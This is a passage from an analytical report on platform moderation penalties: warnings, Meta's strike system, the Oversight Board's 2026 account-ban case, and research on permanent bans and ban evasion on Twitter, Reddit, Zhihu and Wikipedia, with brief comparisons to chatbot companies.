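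People may break rules when they are angriest and then calm down without a moderator's help. To separate this calming from the effect of a removal, the researchers used the delay before a removal, which was longer than two hours in about 40 percent of cases. They found users who had commented again during this delay and compared that comment with the first one after the removal. They matched each of these users with someone whose removal came slightly later, so that both had the same time to cool off but only one had had a comment removed by then. There were 1,139 matched pairs for comments in the same discussion and 775 for comments elsewhere on the forum.

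In both cases, a removal made the user's next comment less likely to break the rules. It did not measurably reduce swearing or make people more persuasive, although a simple before-and-after comparison had suggested both. The method covers only that next comment, so the effect might have been very brief. Srinivasan and colleagues also could not follow people who switched accounts, and users whose comments were removed left the forum at somewhat higher rates than others.

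Explanations may add to the effect. SMGI describes a study of 32 million Reddit posts in which researchers estimated that explaining every removal could make another removal 20 percent less likely. Explanations from bots did as well as those from people. The study found an association, however, and forums that explain their decisions may also be better run in other ways.

In *Who, Why, and How*, Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) examined 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit from 2021 to 2025. They classed users as compliant unless they sharply reduced their posting or had an unusually high share of later posts removed. Compliance was 5 to 8 percentage points higher after a message from a bot than after one from a human moderator or a shared moderator account. This fits poorly with SMGI's warning that automated enforcement leaves people feeling disrespected. But more than half of the bots'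 messages concerned account issues, such as an account being too new to post. The difference persisted across types of violation, though bots may still have handled the clearer cases within each type.

Harmful or illegal content was the hardest to deal with. Average compliance was 77 percent, compared with 88 percent for formatting mistakes, and more people sharply reduced their posting. Few features of a message's wording correlated with better behaviour, and longer messages correlated with more repeat violations. Zhou and colleagues call these violations "stoppable but not easily changeable" through wording and recommend graduated enforcement instead. Their study is observational, so the link between longer messages and repeat violations may arise because moderators write their longest messages to the worst offenders.

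Reddit has also tested telling people a forum's rules while they are still writing. In *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024), the automated moderator removed 34.9 percent fewer posts from users who received this guidance. Human moderators did not remove significantly fewer, and among users who went on to post, the moderators removed more, perhaps because some bad posts now passed the automated check and reached them.

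### Information, threats and legitimacy

A warning might work by informing people of a rule, by threatening a penalty, or by persuading them that the enforcer is legitimate. The evidence is strongest for informing people, because the Facebook lesson and Reddit's guidance both improved behaviour without a new threat. Threats have less support, because the warnings that stressed the penalty did poorly on Twitter. The evidence for legitimacy comes mostly from surveys. Joshua Tucker, one of the researchers behind the Twitter experiment, suggested a fourth possibility to Popular Science, that perhaps "all that really matters is people realizing that somebody's watching them".

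None of these studies involved language models, and chatbots would lack some of what made the messages effective. The Twitter warnings carried news about an account the recipient had chosen to follow, whereas people who use a chatbot in private don't see other users' penalties. Katsaros and colleagues also argue that fair treatment matters to people partly because it signals that they belong to a group, and that treatment by outsiders has no such meaning. Someone alone with a chatbot may not feel part of any community, so a polite notice from the company could do less to build legitimacy than a moderator's reply does on a forum.

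Information should help most with people who misuse a model by mistake. Suppose a novelist asks how a character could poison a rival, and the company records a violation. The novelist learns from a refusal that the model won't answer, but not that the company has counted the request against them. A notice that identifies the request and explains the rule would let them appeal or avoid another violation. A vague warning would not. Some of the people Yildirim and colleagues warned wrote back to ask which tweets had led to the warning.

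Curious users may already know the rule. Someone who asks for bomb-making instructions just to see what happens has little to gain from the answer and may assume that nobody is paying attention. A mild warning could be enough to stop them, though the Twitter results suggest that the company might have to repeat it. Silently tightening the account's filters would block more of the harmful answers, but if the Facebook results carry over, it would not change what the person tries to do. A warning might encourage the few people who treat getting past a model's safeguards as a game.

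A person with a settled plan, such as running a scam, knows that the company forbids it and is unlikely to care whether the process is fair. A warning can then deter them only by threatening a penalty, and that threat is weak if they can continue on another account or with another company's model. They also learn from the warning that the company has noticed. If it identifies the request that gave them away, the same detail that helps the novelist comply can help them rephrase.

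## Meta's strike system and the ban its Oversight Board reviewed

Meta's penalties rest on the idea that most people who break a rule need an explanation more than a punishment. A Facebook user can collect six strikes before Meta stops them from posting altogether, but they can lose the account over one credible death threat. Meta has published several figures to support its leniency toward ordinary violations, but none has a comparison group. In June 2026 the Oversight Board, a panel that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, examined a permanent ban for the first time. The banned user had threatened a journalist on Instagram.

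### Strikes and immediate bans

According to Meta's *Counting strikes*, whether a removed post earns a strike depends on its severity, context and age. Most violations earn no strike if the post is more than 90 days old, or more than four years old for severe violations. Some violations never earn a strike, such as sharing your own financial details, which Meta removes to prevent fraud. If Meta removes several posts at once without having notified the user each time, it may count them as a single strike. A user caught late can therefore end up with fewer strikes than someone who posted the same things and was caught promptly. All strikes expire after a year.

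On Facebook, strikes for most violations lead to the restrictions that Meta lists in Meta's *Restricting accounts*:

| Strikes | Restriction on Facebook |
|---|---|
| 1 | Warning only |
| 2–6 | Loss of specific features, such as posting in groups, for a limited time |
| 7 | No posting or commenting for 1 day |
| 8 | No posting or commenting for 3 days |
| 9 | No posting or commenting for 7 days |
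| 10 or more | No posting or commenting for 30 days |

A user who breaks one of the stricter rules, such as the one on dangerous organisations, can also lose access to advertising or live video from the first strike. People who keep offending eventually lose their accounts. Meta has separate thresholds for standard and severe strikes, but its published list of penalties does not include either number.

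On the second track, Meta can disable an account without first going through the graduated penalties. Meta's *Disabling accounts* gives the example of child sexual exploitation, for which Meta disables an account after one offence. Violations involving high-risk drugs, human exploitation or a genuine risk of physical harm can have the same result. Meta also tries to disable accounts owned by certain people, including convicted sex offenders and people getting around an earlier restriction. It may also act on likes, saved posts or membership of a group that it has removed. For violations Meta considers egregious, reviewers decide case by case and may take earlier strikes into account.

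YouTube and TikTok both let strikes expire after 90 days, about a quarter of Meta's period. YouTube may remove a channel that gets three strikes within that time. *Supporting creators with an updated account enforcement system* (de Bailliencourt, 2023) announced that TikTok would count strikes separately for each feature, such as comments or live video, and for each policy, such as the one on bullying. TikTok permanently bans accounts that get too many strikes for one feature, for one policy or in total, but it did not publish the thresholds. The new system replaced one that used temporary bans, which creators found confusing and which TikTok thought might not deter repeat offenders efficiently. TikTok found that almost 90 percent of repeat violators consistently offended through the same feature, although people who mostly write comments would naturally do most of their offending in comments.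 Someone who broke a rule every hundred days could have four active strikes on Facebook, instead of one on YouTube or TikTok, but with four they would lose access to only a few features.

### The 2023 reform

Facebook's earlier rules quickly led to month-long blocks, according to Fortune (2023), and users called the experience "Facebook jail". The Oversight Board had pressed Meta for more proportionate penalties. In February 2023, Meta's vice president of content policy, Bickert, announced in *How We’re Improving Facebook’s Penalty System* that restrictions on posting would typically begin only at the seventh violation. Restrictions could still come earlier in groups, and serious violations would still have immediate consequences.

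Part of the reasoning was that Facebook often penalised people who meant no harm. Bickert gives the example of someone who jokes that they are kidnapping a friend when they are taking the friend to dinner. This person would learn little about the rule from a 30-day block, which may hurt them badly if they run a business through Facebook.

Bickert also argued that long blocks sometimes kept bad actors on the site for longer, because the blocks made it harder to spot trends in their violations. Blocked users collect no strikes because they can't post. A user who broke a rule on the day each 30-day block ended would collect only about twelve strikes in a year, after which the oldest would begin to expire. If Meta's threshold for disabling an account were higher than that, the user would never reach it. A user who was free to post could reach it within days. Under the current ladder, 30-day blocks,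 and the slowdown they cause, begin only at the tenth strike.

The drawback is that persistent offenders can post more violations in the meantime. Bickert did not expect the change to materially affect how much violating content people see, because Meta would keep removing the same posts. But removal comes after posting, so this holds only if the old blocks prevented little violating content or if Meta now removes persistent offenders fast enough to compensate. She published no figures on either point.

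### Testing the 80 percent figure

Meta's main evidence for leniency was that nearly 80 percent of users with few strikes do not violate its policies again in the next 60 days. Bickert took this to mean that most people respond well to a warning and an explanation. The figure can't support that conclusion because Meta reported no comparison with similar users whose posts it removed without explanation, or whom it blocked for a month.

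The 80 percent also includes people whom Facebook penalised by mistake. Someone whose dinner joke sets off a classifier will probably go two months without doing so again, whatever the notice says, so the more mistakes Facebook makes, the lower its overall reoffence rate will tend to be. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 penalised users, 400 did nothing wrong and 5 percent of them receive another strike, compared with 30 percent of the 600 real offenders. Overall, 80 percent of the group avoid another strike, but only 70 percent of the real offenders do.

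Meta published the figure on the day it announced the reform, so unless the data came from an unannounced trial, they describe users under the old penalties. Some of those users may have been blocked from posting for half of the 60 days. If so, the result was good partly because they could not post, and the figure is poor evidence for ending such blocks.

YouTube's figures show how easily such rates could support the opposite policy. YouTube reported in 2019 that 94 percent of users who received a first strike never got a second. That figure dates from a time when a first violation brought a strike. YouTube then replaced this first strike with a warning, and *An update to Community Guidelines warnings* later stated that more than 80 percent of warned creators never violate YouTube's policies again. The two figures are not fairly comparable, because the earlier one counts second strikes and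 the later one counts any violation, and YouTube may have become better at detecting violations in between. Taken at face value, they would suggest that repeat offending rose from 6 percent to nearly 20 percent once the penalty became milder, and this comparison is no worse than the ones the companies themselves invite.

Bickert's view has better support from Horta Ribeiro and colleagues' study of Facebook comments, which found that deleting a first offender's comment with a warning roughly halved their detected violations over the following week. The study doesn't show where heavier penalties should start. Bickert cited an internal analysis in favour of starting them at the seventh strike, but she did not publish it or name the alternatives Meta considered.

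### Courses that erase a strike

In the summer of 2024, Meta began letting some Facebook creators erase a first strike by completing a short course on the rule they had broken. That December, it extended the offer to everyone on Facebook and began introducing it on Instagram (Meta, *Expanding our focus on better explaining our policies*, 2024). Users can take a course once every 12 months, and completing it also lifts any restrictions that came with the strike. Meta excludes the most serious violations, such as sexual exploitation and the sale of high-risk drugs.

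Meta's *Creating Opportunities to Remove Strikes through Policy Education* (2025) reports that from 12 January to 10 April 2025, 7.1 million eligible Facebook users opened the notice about their violation, 2.6 million started the course and 2.1 million finished it, or about three in ten of those who opened the notice. On Instagram, about 730,000 opened the notice, 340,000 started the course and 290,000 finished it, or about four in ten of those who opened the notice.

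Meta has published much less about the effect on behaviour. After the trial with creators, it reported a 15 percent increase in people who felt they better understood its policies and enforcement. It also said that users who had erased a strike became less likely to break the same rule again, but it gave no figure. Users chose whether to take the course, and those who did were probably more willing to follow the rules anyway. The earlier Facebook experiment with a lesson after a removal avoided this problem and found a small improvement.

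Most users who started the course also answered a survey about what had happened. Nearly half of the Facebook respondents said they hadn't known the rule, which supports the case for education. More than 35 percent, or over 700,000 people in three months, chose "You misunderstood my post". Many of them were no doubt wrong, but they were taking the course for an offence they denied committing. The notice has one button to appeal and another to remove the warning. The course reliably clears the record and an appeal may fail, so even people with a good case have reason to take the course. If many do, the number of successful appeals will understate Meta's mistakes.

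Meta removes the strike as soon as the user finishes its course. YouTube is stricter, keeping the warning for another 90 days and issuing a strike if the user breaks the same policy in that time. Users therefore still face some threat of a penalty while the course is fresh in their minds, but neither company has published a comparison that would show whether this matters.

### Choosing penalties by prediction

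Under a strike system, the penalty depends mostly on how many violations a user has. Wilson and colleagues instead tried a system on Instagram and Facebook that predicts how an account would respond to each available penalty and uses those predictions to choose one.

The predictions use information such as the account's age, its recent activity and its earlier penalties. For each possible action, the system estimates how much abuse would follow and how much legitimate use the service would lose. It then picks the action with the lowest value of

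predicted abuse + *w* × predicted loss of legitimate use.

In the paper's spam example, setting *w* to 5 means that blocking one legitimate post is as bad as letting five spam posts through. Meta adjusts the weights to keep the burden on legitimate users within a fixed budget. The system retrains every day on the results of the actions it has taken. It also tries actions that don't currently look best, to collect data on whether they have started to work.

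The engineers tested the system on scraping, in which programs copy users' data in bulk. They took accounts that a classifier had flagged as automated and randomly assigned each to the new system or to Meta's existing rules. On Instagram, with about 546,000 accounts in each group, the new system reduced scraping by 59 percent over two weeks. On Facebook, the reduction was 4.5 percent. Neither experiment found a significant loss of legitimate activity. Wilson and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the quality of the old rules. Instagram's old rules disabled every account above a certain score and did nothing to the rest, so most of the 59 percent reduction may come simply from having several penalties to choose from.

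Both experiments measured abuse account by account, and the model leaves out any effect that penalising one account has on others. If a scraper lost one account and moved to another outside the experiment, that would count as a success. Some of the measured reductions could therefore reflect abuse moving to other accounts.

A few months before these trials, the engineers had tested a warning that suspected scrapers had to acknowledge before they could continue. Adding it to the available actions reduced scraping by 15 percent over two weeks, and the system selected it in 13 percent of cases. A month later, that share had fallen to 4 percent. Some abusive accounts had resumed scraping almost as soon as the warning appeared, evidently because their operators had learned to get past it. Overall scraping was still falling, and the system was using other penalties instead, without anyone having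 rewritten its rules.

A service can't easily announce such penalties in advance. Two people with the same violations may receive different penalties, and neither could look up the reason. That may be acceptable for bots that copy data, but it is much harder to defend when the service penalizes a person for something they wrote.

### An account with ten restrictions

The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), published on 4 June, describes the case of a man with more than 70,000 followers on Instagram. Meta disabled his account in 2025 and then asked the Board whether it had been right to do so. It referred five posts, which Meta's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026) dates to between December 2024 and July 2025. Two showed a bullseye over a female journalist's face, and a third used a sexual insult against her. The remaining two did not concern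 her. One directed an anti-gay slur at politicians, and the other showed a couple in an apparent sex act and called for their deportation.

Meta did not act on the threats until the journalist complained to employees she knew. They escalated her case twice. The first time, Meta removed the insult and added a strike. The second time, its reviewers found the two threats and permanently disabled the account. They also disabled other accounts linked to the same man, two of which had posted about the journalist. He still posts on other companies' platforms, where his audience is much smaller.

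Before the ban, Meta had restricted the account ten times, seven of them for 30 days. The restrictions only stopped the user from broadcasting live, so he could still publish pictures and text, including the kind of posts Meta was penalising him for. Meta told the Board that it does not temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for violations.

The account also had nearly enough strikes for Meta to disable it automatically. Meta disabled it sooner because it judged that the threats put the journalist's life at risk. The Oversight Board agreed that a permanent ban was the least intrusive way to keep her safe. It gave some weight to the account holder's record, which in its view showed that he did not respond to warnings or escalating sanctions.

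That inference is weak because the sanctions had barely escalated. A longer ban on live video means little to someone who offends in ordinary posts. Elsewhere in the decision, the Board doubts that the restriction works as a penalty, noting that only users with more than 1,000 followers can broadcast live and that many never do. Repeated warnings failed to change this man's conduct, but the record can't show whether a month without posting would have done so. Even so, the threats were severe enough to justify the ban without any earlier strikes.

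### Conflicting rules and missing steps

The Oversight Board upheld the ban but criticised much of the system behind it. It found that Meta's published thresholds contradict each other. Meta warns of 30-day posting restrictions after five strikes in *Disabling accounts*, but only after ten in *Restricting accounts*. Both pages still carried these numbers in late July 2026. The Board also found it hard to tell an "egregious" violation, for which Meta can disable an account immediately, from a "severe" one, which counts as a heavier strike. Instagram users had even less information, because Meta had not published the full set of restrictions that apply to them.

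The Board's main concern about proportionality was that Meta has too few steps in its penalties, with none on Instagram between losing live video and losing the account. The Board suggested a read-only mode, in which users can browse but not post, and thought it more likely to influence behaviour than a ban on live video, though it cited no research for this. The Roblox experiments suggest that a read-only mode would help mainly while it was in force, and that users with several accounts would avoid much of its effect. Even so, a read-only month would have kept this man from posting threats on his main account during that time.

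For egregious violations, Meta also has no option between disabling the account permanently and letting strikes accumulate. The Board would prefer a long suspension with a fixed end where there are mitigating factors. Meta already has such a penalty for public figures who incite or praise violence during civil unrest, whom it may restrict for longer than usual.

The Board thought the delay harmed both people involved. The journalist remained exposed to the threats, and someone without her contacts would have had no recourse. The account holder lost chances to understand what he had done wrong and correct it, because Meta penalised several of his violations only during the escalated review. He probably suffered little from this after so many warnings, but the general point is sound, because a user whose violations all come to light in one review goes from apparent tolerance to a ban without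 the steps in between.

The Board received more than 750 public comments that met its terms for submission, most of them from people who had lost accounts. Many wrote that Meta had wrongly accused them of posting child sexual exploitation content. Others had lost accounts after strangers broke into them, or had appeals rejected within moments. One commenter in the Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal* (2026) said Meta wrongly suspended a Facebook account, admitted the mistake and restored it, but left the linked Instagram account disabled. Account linking helped Meta remove the man who threatened the journalist, but it can also spread a single error to all of a person's linked accounts.

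These comments can't show how often Meta bans the wrong person, because people with a grievance had the most reason to write and the Board did not verify their claims. Even a low error rate would be serious at Meta's scale. Board member Michael McConnell says in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed* that Meta disables billions of accounts a year, and that many of these decisions are entirely legitimate and many others inexplicable.

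### Principles for rules, reasons, appeals and reporting

Because the case was a pilot, the Oversight Board made no formal recommendations to Meta. Instead, it set out fairly detailed principles of due process for social media companies in general. Little in them depends on public posts, so they would apply almost as well to an AI company that bans users and hears their appeals.

Companies should publish which violations lead to strikes, which can end an account at once, and how many strikes lead to each penalty, including permanent loss of the account. They should have enough levels of penalty that a proportionate one is usually available. If a company's services have different rules, it should explain the differences.

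When a company imposes a penalty, it should promptly tell the user, in a language they understand, which rule it applied, what the sanction is and how to appeal. Users should be able to see their record of violations and learn whether automation or a government request played a part. The Board wants this access to continue after a ban, because people who have lost their accounts need it as much as anyone.

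An appeal should let the user explain in writing why the decision was wrong, not just rerun the same automated check on the same material. The Board wants companies to prioritize human review in borderline cases, especially where someone has lost their account over a single violation.

The Board asks Meta to publish the number of accounts disabled under each track, the number disabled after a government request and the number referred to the police, all broken down by region and language. It does not ask how many appeals succeed or how many penalised users reoffend. Without those figures, the public would know how often Meta bans people but not whether it bans the right ones or whether the lighter penalties change anyone's behaviour. When it opened the case, the Board invited research on how well punitive measures work, but its decision discusses none.

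The last principle concerns threats that move between platforms. The Board wants companies to share information about accounts that credibly threaten serious violence, as they already do for terrorism and child safety. Such sharing could have helped the journalist, whose harasser remains active elsewhere. But a mistaken ban would do more harm if other companies acted on it without checking.

SMEX, a digital-rights group in West Asia and North Africa, welcomed the decision and pointed out that some of this is already law in the European Union. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to give a statement of reasons when they restrict an account, including clear information on how to seek redress. SMEX goes further than the Board in wanting every violation to be open to appeal. It also wants Meta to bar reviewers from hearing appeals against their own decisions, which the Board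 had already recommended in an October 2025 case.

### The case for discretion and speed

Meta defends case-by-case decisions on the grounds that they let it "remain flexible and respond swiftly to high-risk accounts". The case supports this to some extent. The account had not reached the threshold for automatic removal, so a reviewer who followed the strike count would have left it up. No list can cover every form a threat takes, and a list of forbidden words would miss a bullseye drawn over a photograph. The Oversight Board accepts that overly prescriptive criteria lead to robotic analysis that misses signs of danger, and it asks for more detailed criteria that still leave reviewers room to consider context.

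If users know exactly how many strikes end an account, a persistent offender can stop one short and wait for the oldest to expire, a risk the Board does not discuss. Xbox publishes its full scale anyway, and the benefit to most users of knowing the rules probably outweighs this risk. Meta could reduce it by keeping its discretion to remove people who are plainly gaming the count.

The need for speed is a strong reason not to hold a hearing before a ban, but a much weaker reason not to review the ban properly afterwards. When someone's life may be at risk, Meta can disable the account first and have a person examine the appeal later. The Board's principles don't prevent this. The Board objects to appeals that merely repeat the same automated check, and it asks for human review to take priority in borderline cases. Meeting those demands requires money more than time. Wilson and colleagues list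 the size of the appeals team among the costs an enforcement system has to balance.

Meta was also slow to use its discretion in this case. Although its reviewers could have removed the account as soon as the first threat appeared, they did not look at it until the journalist's contacts intervened. Better criteria might have helped them recognise the threats, but only if someone had sent them the posts.

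### Meta's reply and a second case

Meta welcomed the decision and promised to publish initial responses after a review, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process*. McConnell credits the company with already working on some of the problems. Earlier in 2026, the company had launched an AI support assistant that helps users see why Meta removed a post and follow an appeal. The assistant may improve explanations but does not provide the human review the Board wants for borderline cases. In *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, Constantin (2026) reported in July that the only way to appeal a wrongful ban was often through more AI.

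The Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026) describes the Board's second account case, announced on 2 December 2026. In February Meta had permanently disabled an Instagram account whose profile picture showed leaders of the Iron Guard, a Romanian fascist movement, and whose name contained a racial slur. The account had posted nothing else. Meta would have removed the same picture as an ordinary violation if the user had shared it in a post, but it took the profile picture to express the account's identity and purpose. Two users had reported the account and a human reviewer had examined it, so the case is more about how much a reviewer can infer about someone's intentions from a name and a photograph than about careless automation. The Board has said it expects to issue formal recommendations in future account cases. Meta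 would not have to follow them, but it would have to respond within 60 days.

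## Permanent bans and users who return on social platforms

A permanent ban closes an account, but its owner can usually open another. On social platforms, the ban can still be more than a short interruption, because returning users often have a smaller audience than before. The clearest evidence comes from supporters of the Islamic State, the jihadist group, who kept returning to Twitter in 2015.

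### Islamic State supporters on Twitter

Some counterterrorism professionals and some Islamic State supporters argued that removing accounts was futile because their owners would make new ones. Berger and Perez (2016), in *The Islamic State's Diminishing Returns on Twitter*, tested this argument on English-speaking supporters. Twitter called the penalty a suspension, but it worked as a ban because the account's tweets disappeared and its owner needed a new account to return.

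Berger and Perez found the accounts through a list kept by a supporter who went by Baqiya Shoutout and publicised new accounts so that people whom Twitter had removed could find each other again. They collected the list occasionally from June to October 2015 and almost daily for a month from 21 August, when it typically held more than 1,000 accounts. They dropped accounts with more than 9,500 followers, none of which openly supported the group. They compared each day's list with the previous one to see which accounts had vanished.

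From 25 August to 21 September, about 1.8 percent of the accounts disappeared on an average day. If the removals had been spread evenly, about four in ten accounts would have disappeared within four weeks. The network survived because people came back, but it did not grow. An average account had 300 to 400 followers.

The researchers then examined the four users who had returned most often. They identified these users by their display names and similar profiles, and added up the followers of all the accounts each person was running at the time. All four lost followers over the period. Two went several days without another removal but still had far fewer followers than before.

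The likely reason is that a new account starts with no followers. Each former follower has to notice that the old account has gone, find the new one and follow it, and some never do. The next removal repeats the process with fewer followers. A hypothetical user with 1,000 followers who won back 70 percent of them after each removal would have about 170 after five removals.

Islamic State supporters could easily get new Twitter accounts. They hijacked abandoned accounts, shared ones that others had created in bulk, and disguised their location to avoid Twitter's checks on email addresses and phone numbers. One self-described hacker claimed to have more than 52,000 accounts to give away. Baqiya Shoutout's guide for returning users therefore concentrated on rebuilding their followers. But the familiar names and slogans that followers looked for also helped opponents find the new accounts. By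 early 2016, activists hostile to the Islamic State were searching for "Baqiya Shoutout" to find accounts to report.

The evidence on individual users is thin. It comes from four people chosen because Twitter had removed them so often, and Berger and Perez had no comparison group of similar users whom Twitter had not removed. Interest in Islamic State may have been falling anyway. Berger and Perez would also have missed anyone who came back under an unfamiliar name. Still, it is plausible that the removals caused the decline, which continued. The Program on Extremism's *Digital Decay* (2017), which covers 845,646 tweets by 1,782 pro-Islamic State accounts from February 2016 onwards, also describes an uneven fall in activity.

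If Berger and Perez are right, these four users came back and went on breaking the rules, but the bans still worked because fewer people saw them do it.

### Closing forums on Reddit

Reddit has closed whole forums and let their members keep their accounts. In the summer of 2015 it closed r/fatpeoplehate, which ridiculed fat people, and r/CoonTown, a racist forum. In June 2020 it closed about 2,000 more at once under a new rule against hateful content. Because the accounts stayed open, researchers could see what members wrote elsewhere on the site without having to find them under new names.

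*You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues, 2017) studied the two 2015 closures. It listed the words most typical of each forum, kept those used mostly as hate speech, and counted them in the posts of about 25,500 members and an equal number of similar users. *The Great Ban* (Cima, Trujillo and colleagues, 2024) followed regular members of the 15 most popular forums closed in 2020. A classifier scored each of their comments elsewhere on Reddit for toxicity, from 0 to 1, for seven months before the closures and seven months after. *Investigating the heterogeneous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (Cima, Tessa and colleagues, 2024), by much the same team, added a comparison group of about 17,000 users of three mainstream forums. *Can hate speech be banned online?* (Di Lizia and Shevchenko, 2026) covered 112 of the forums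 closed in 2020 and counted slurs in nearly all Reddit comments from that year.

| Study | Measure | Members who left Reddit | Change among those who stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chandrasekharan and colleagues | Words typical of the closed forums | 21% and 19%, against 10% and 16% of similar users | At least 80% fewer |
| Cima and colleagues, first study | Toxicity score outside the closed forums | 15.6% | 6.6% lower |
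| Cima and colleagues, second study | Toxicity score outside the closed forums | 15.6%, against about 2% of the comparison group | 4.1% lower |
| Di Lizia and Shevchenko | Slurs outside the closed forums | No more than other users | About 20% fewer |

The 80 percent fall is so much larger mainly because of what the researchers counted. As Di Lizia and Shevchenko point out, the 2015 study included posts in the closed forums. Members could no longer write those, so the count would have fallen even if they had not changed how they wrote anywhere else. The word lists also came from the forums' own slang, which people have less reason to use elsewhere. The 2020 studies looked only at the rest of Reddit and found a much smaller change. Slurs may have fallen more than toxicity scores because the scores also count ordinary swearing and insults, which Reddit's new rule did not target.

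In the first study by Cima and colleagues, toxicity scores rose by more than 0.1 for 5 percent of users after the closures. That increase is more than 70 percent of the typical score beforehand, which was about 0.14. Some of these increases are probably due to chance, since the average score of someone who posts little can change a lot. But in the second study, the standard deviation of the scores rose from 0.083 to 0.101 among the forums' members and only from 0.067 to 0.073 in the comparison group, which suggests that chance is not the whole explanation.

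The two teams that studied the 2020 closures disagree about whether the closures made more users leave Reddit. Di Lizia and Shevchenko found no extra departures, and found that the most active members commented 5 to 10 percent more on the rest of Reddit. The results may differ because the teams followed different users. Cima's team chose people who had commented in the closed forums every month from December to March. Di Lizia and Shevchenko included anyone who had commented there at least once between January and March, so many of their 189,000 users had little reason to leave.

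Di Lizia and Shevchenko think slurs probably fell because people gradually stopped carrying the forums' habits into other discussions, not because they feared punishment. Reddit had acted against forums rather than individuals, and the fall took about ten weeks to level off. A ban on one account would not have the same effect if its owner could return to the same forum under a new name.

Some members tried to rebuild by creating copies such as r/fatpeoplehate2 immediately after the 2015 closure, but Reddit closed them or they became inactive within weeks. Chandrasekharan and colleagues found no significant rise in hate speech in the existing forums where members became more active.

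### Temporary bans on Zhihu

A user who returns from a temporary ban gets the same account back, with its followers. *Social Media Moderation and Content Generation* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), published in *MIS Quarterly*, examined how such users behave afterwards. It is the source of Purdue's finding that users wrote more posts after returning, but lower-quality ones. The study covered 34,258 active users of Zhihu, China's largest question-and-answer site, from September 2020 to January 2021. Zhihu bans users for one day to two weeks for minor offences, and about a fifth of the sample received a ban during that period.

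The researchers measured how each user's answers changed after a first ban, and compared the change with the trend among users Zhihu had not banned. Banned users wrote about 13 percent more answers than expected, which is about half an extra answer over six weeks for someone with the sample's average output of 0.63 answers a week. The new answers were shorter, more negative and less relevant to the question, according to Mitch Daniels School of Management's *Badges, Bans and Building Better Behavior* (2026). The pattern held when the researchers excluded politically motivated bans.

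They attribute it to reactance, the urge to reassert a lost freedom. Another possible explanation is that people are more likely to break a rule when they are posting heavily. Someone who started using the site heavily in November and was banned in December would probably have posted more in January than in September even without the ban. The findings on quality are also somewhat unsettled. Zhang, Wei and colleagues reported in *Social Media Moderations, User Ban, and Content Generation* (2022) that answers became less subjective after a ban, whereas the 2026 account describes them as more subjective.

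Users who post more answers, and worse ones, are not necessarily breaking the rules more often, since a curt, bad-tempered answer can be within the rules. But the study suggests that a user who returns and still has an audience may have little reason to show restraint.

### Detecting a returning user on Wikipedia

In *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion*, Niverthi, Verma and Kumar (2022) studied how well Wikipedia could recognise banned users who come back. They drew 18,707 groups of accounts, each run by one person, from the records of Wikipedia moderators who investigate people secretly running several accounts.

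Within each group, the researchers paired a banned account with its successor, the first account the person opened after the ban. They excluded pairs with another ban in the group between the first ban and the successor's opening. They kept only the first qualifying pair from each group, which left 8,551 pairs.

Half of these evaders came back within five days. Their new accounts lasted a median of three and a half days, compared with 18 days for the old ones. They gave themselves away mainly by editing some of the same pages. On average, 12 percent of the pages edited by either account appeared in both histories, compared with 0.01 percent when the researchers paired the banned account with an unrelated offender. The evaders also reused vocabulary and phrases from their edit comments, and to a lesser extent their usernames.

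About a third of the new accounts outlasted the old ones. Compared with other evaders, the people behind these accounts swore less and chose usernames less like their old ones, but they returned to their old pages even more.

Niverthi and colleagues trained simple statistical models to find ban evaders at three stages. They measured accuracy mainly by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen evader above a randomly chosen non-evader. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

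| Stage | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First ban | Will this person evade the ban? | AUC 0.78 |
| Third edit on the new account | Is this newcomer a banned user? | AUC 0.85 |
| Moderators find the new account misbehaving | Is this offender a banned user? | AUC 0.90 |
| Same stage, for a known evader | Which of about 50 banned accounts was theirs? | Correct account in the top five 99% of the time |

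Detection was most accurate once the new account had already done damage. The third edit is a reasonable point to intervene, because evaders made a median of six edits before moderators stopped them. But most newcomers are legitimate, so even a good model would wrongly flag many of them. Suppose one new account in 100 belongs to an evader. A model with an AUC of 0.85 might catch half the evaders while wrongly flagging about 7 percent of everyone else. Among 10,000 new accounts, it would flag 50 evaders and nearly 700 legitimate newcomers.

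A live system would probably do worse. In the test, the model compared each newcomer with particular banned accounts from a similar period. Wikipedia would have to compare each newcomer with a much longer list, and every comparison could produce a false match. Niverthi and colleagues therefore warn moderators not to penalise anyone on suspicion alone.

Their data also cover only evaders whom moderators caught a second time. The data omit people who came back and behaved well, and people who changed subject and style enough to escape notice. The second group could be large. The researchers cite a 2020 figure from Reddit that its moderators identify only a tenth of evaders.

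### Moving to another service

Some banned users move to another platform instead of returning. Several of the Islamic State supporters moved to Telegram, a messaging app that introduced public channels in September 2015. Two months later, the group's official Arabic channel had over 16,000 followers, but its two main English-language channels had only about 2,000 and 3,000. Telegram then began blocking public channels, and supporters retreated into chat groups of at most 200 or 1,000 people. Outsiders could not find these groups by searching, which protected the groups but made them poor places to recruit. One supporter urged others to go back to Twitter and Facebook, because on Telegram "rarely would you find someone from general public following you". A new web forum had 95 members when its administrators announced it publicly, and gained only seven more in the next three weeks.

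Other research also points to smaller audiences and sometimes worse behaviour. Ali and others, cited by Niverthi and colleagues, found that people banned from Twitter became more active after joining Gab, a social network with looser rules, but lost their audience. Cima and colleagues describe a study in which members of closed Reddit forums became much less active after moving to new sites, although a minority became more toxic and radical. They also cite a study of people who moved from Twitter to Gettr, where politically polarised users were less toxic, probably because they met fewer opponents.

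It is unclear how many people moved to other sites after the 2020 Reddit closures. Cima's team presumes that many of those who stopped posting went elsewhere, but this can't be confirmed from their inactivity on Reddit. Di Lizia and Shevchenko could not match users across sites. They note that Parler, then the largest right-wing alternative, had no surge in sign-ups linked to the closures, and they know of only one forum that tried to move as a whole.

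### What a banned chatbot user loses

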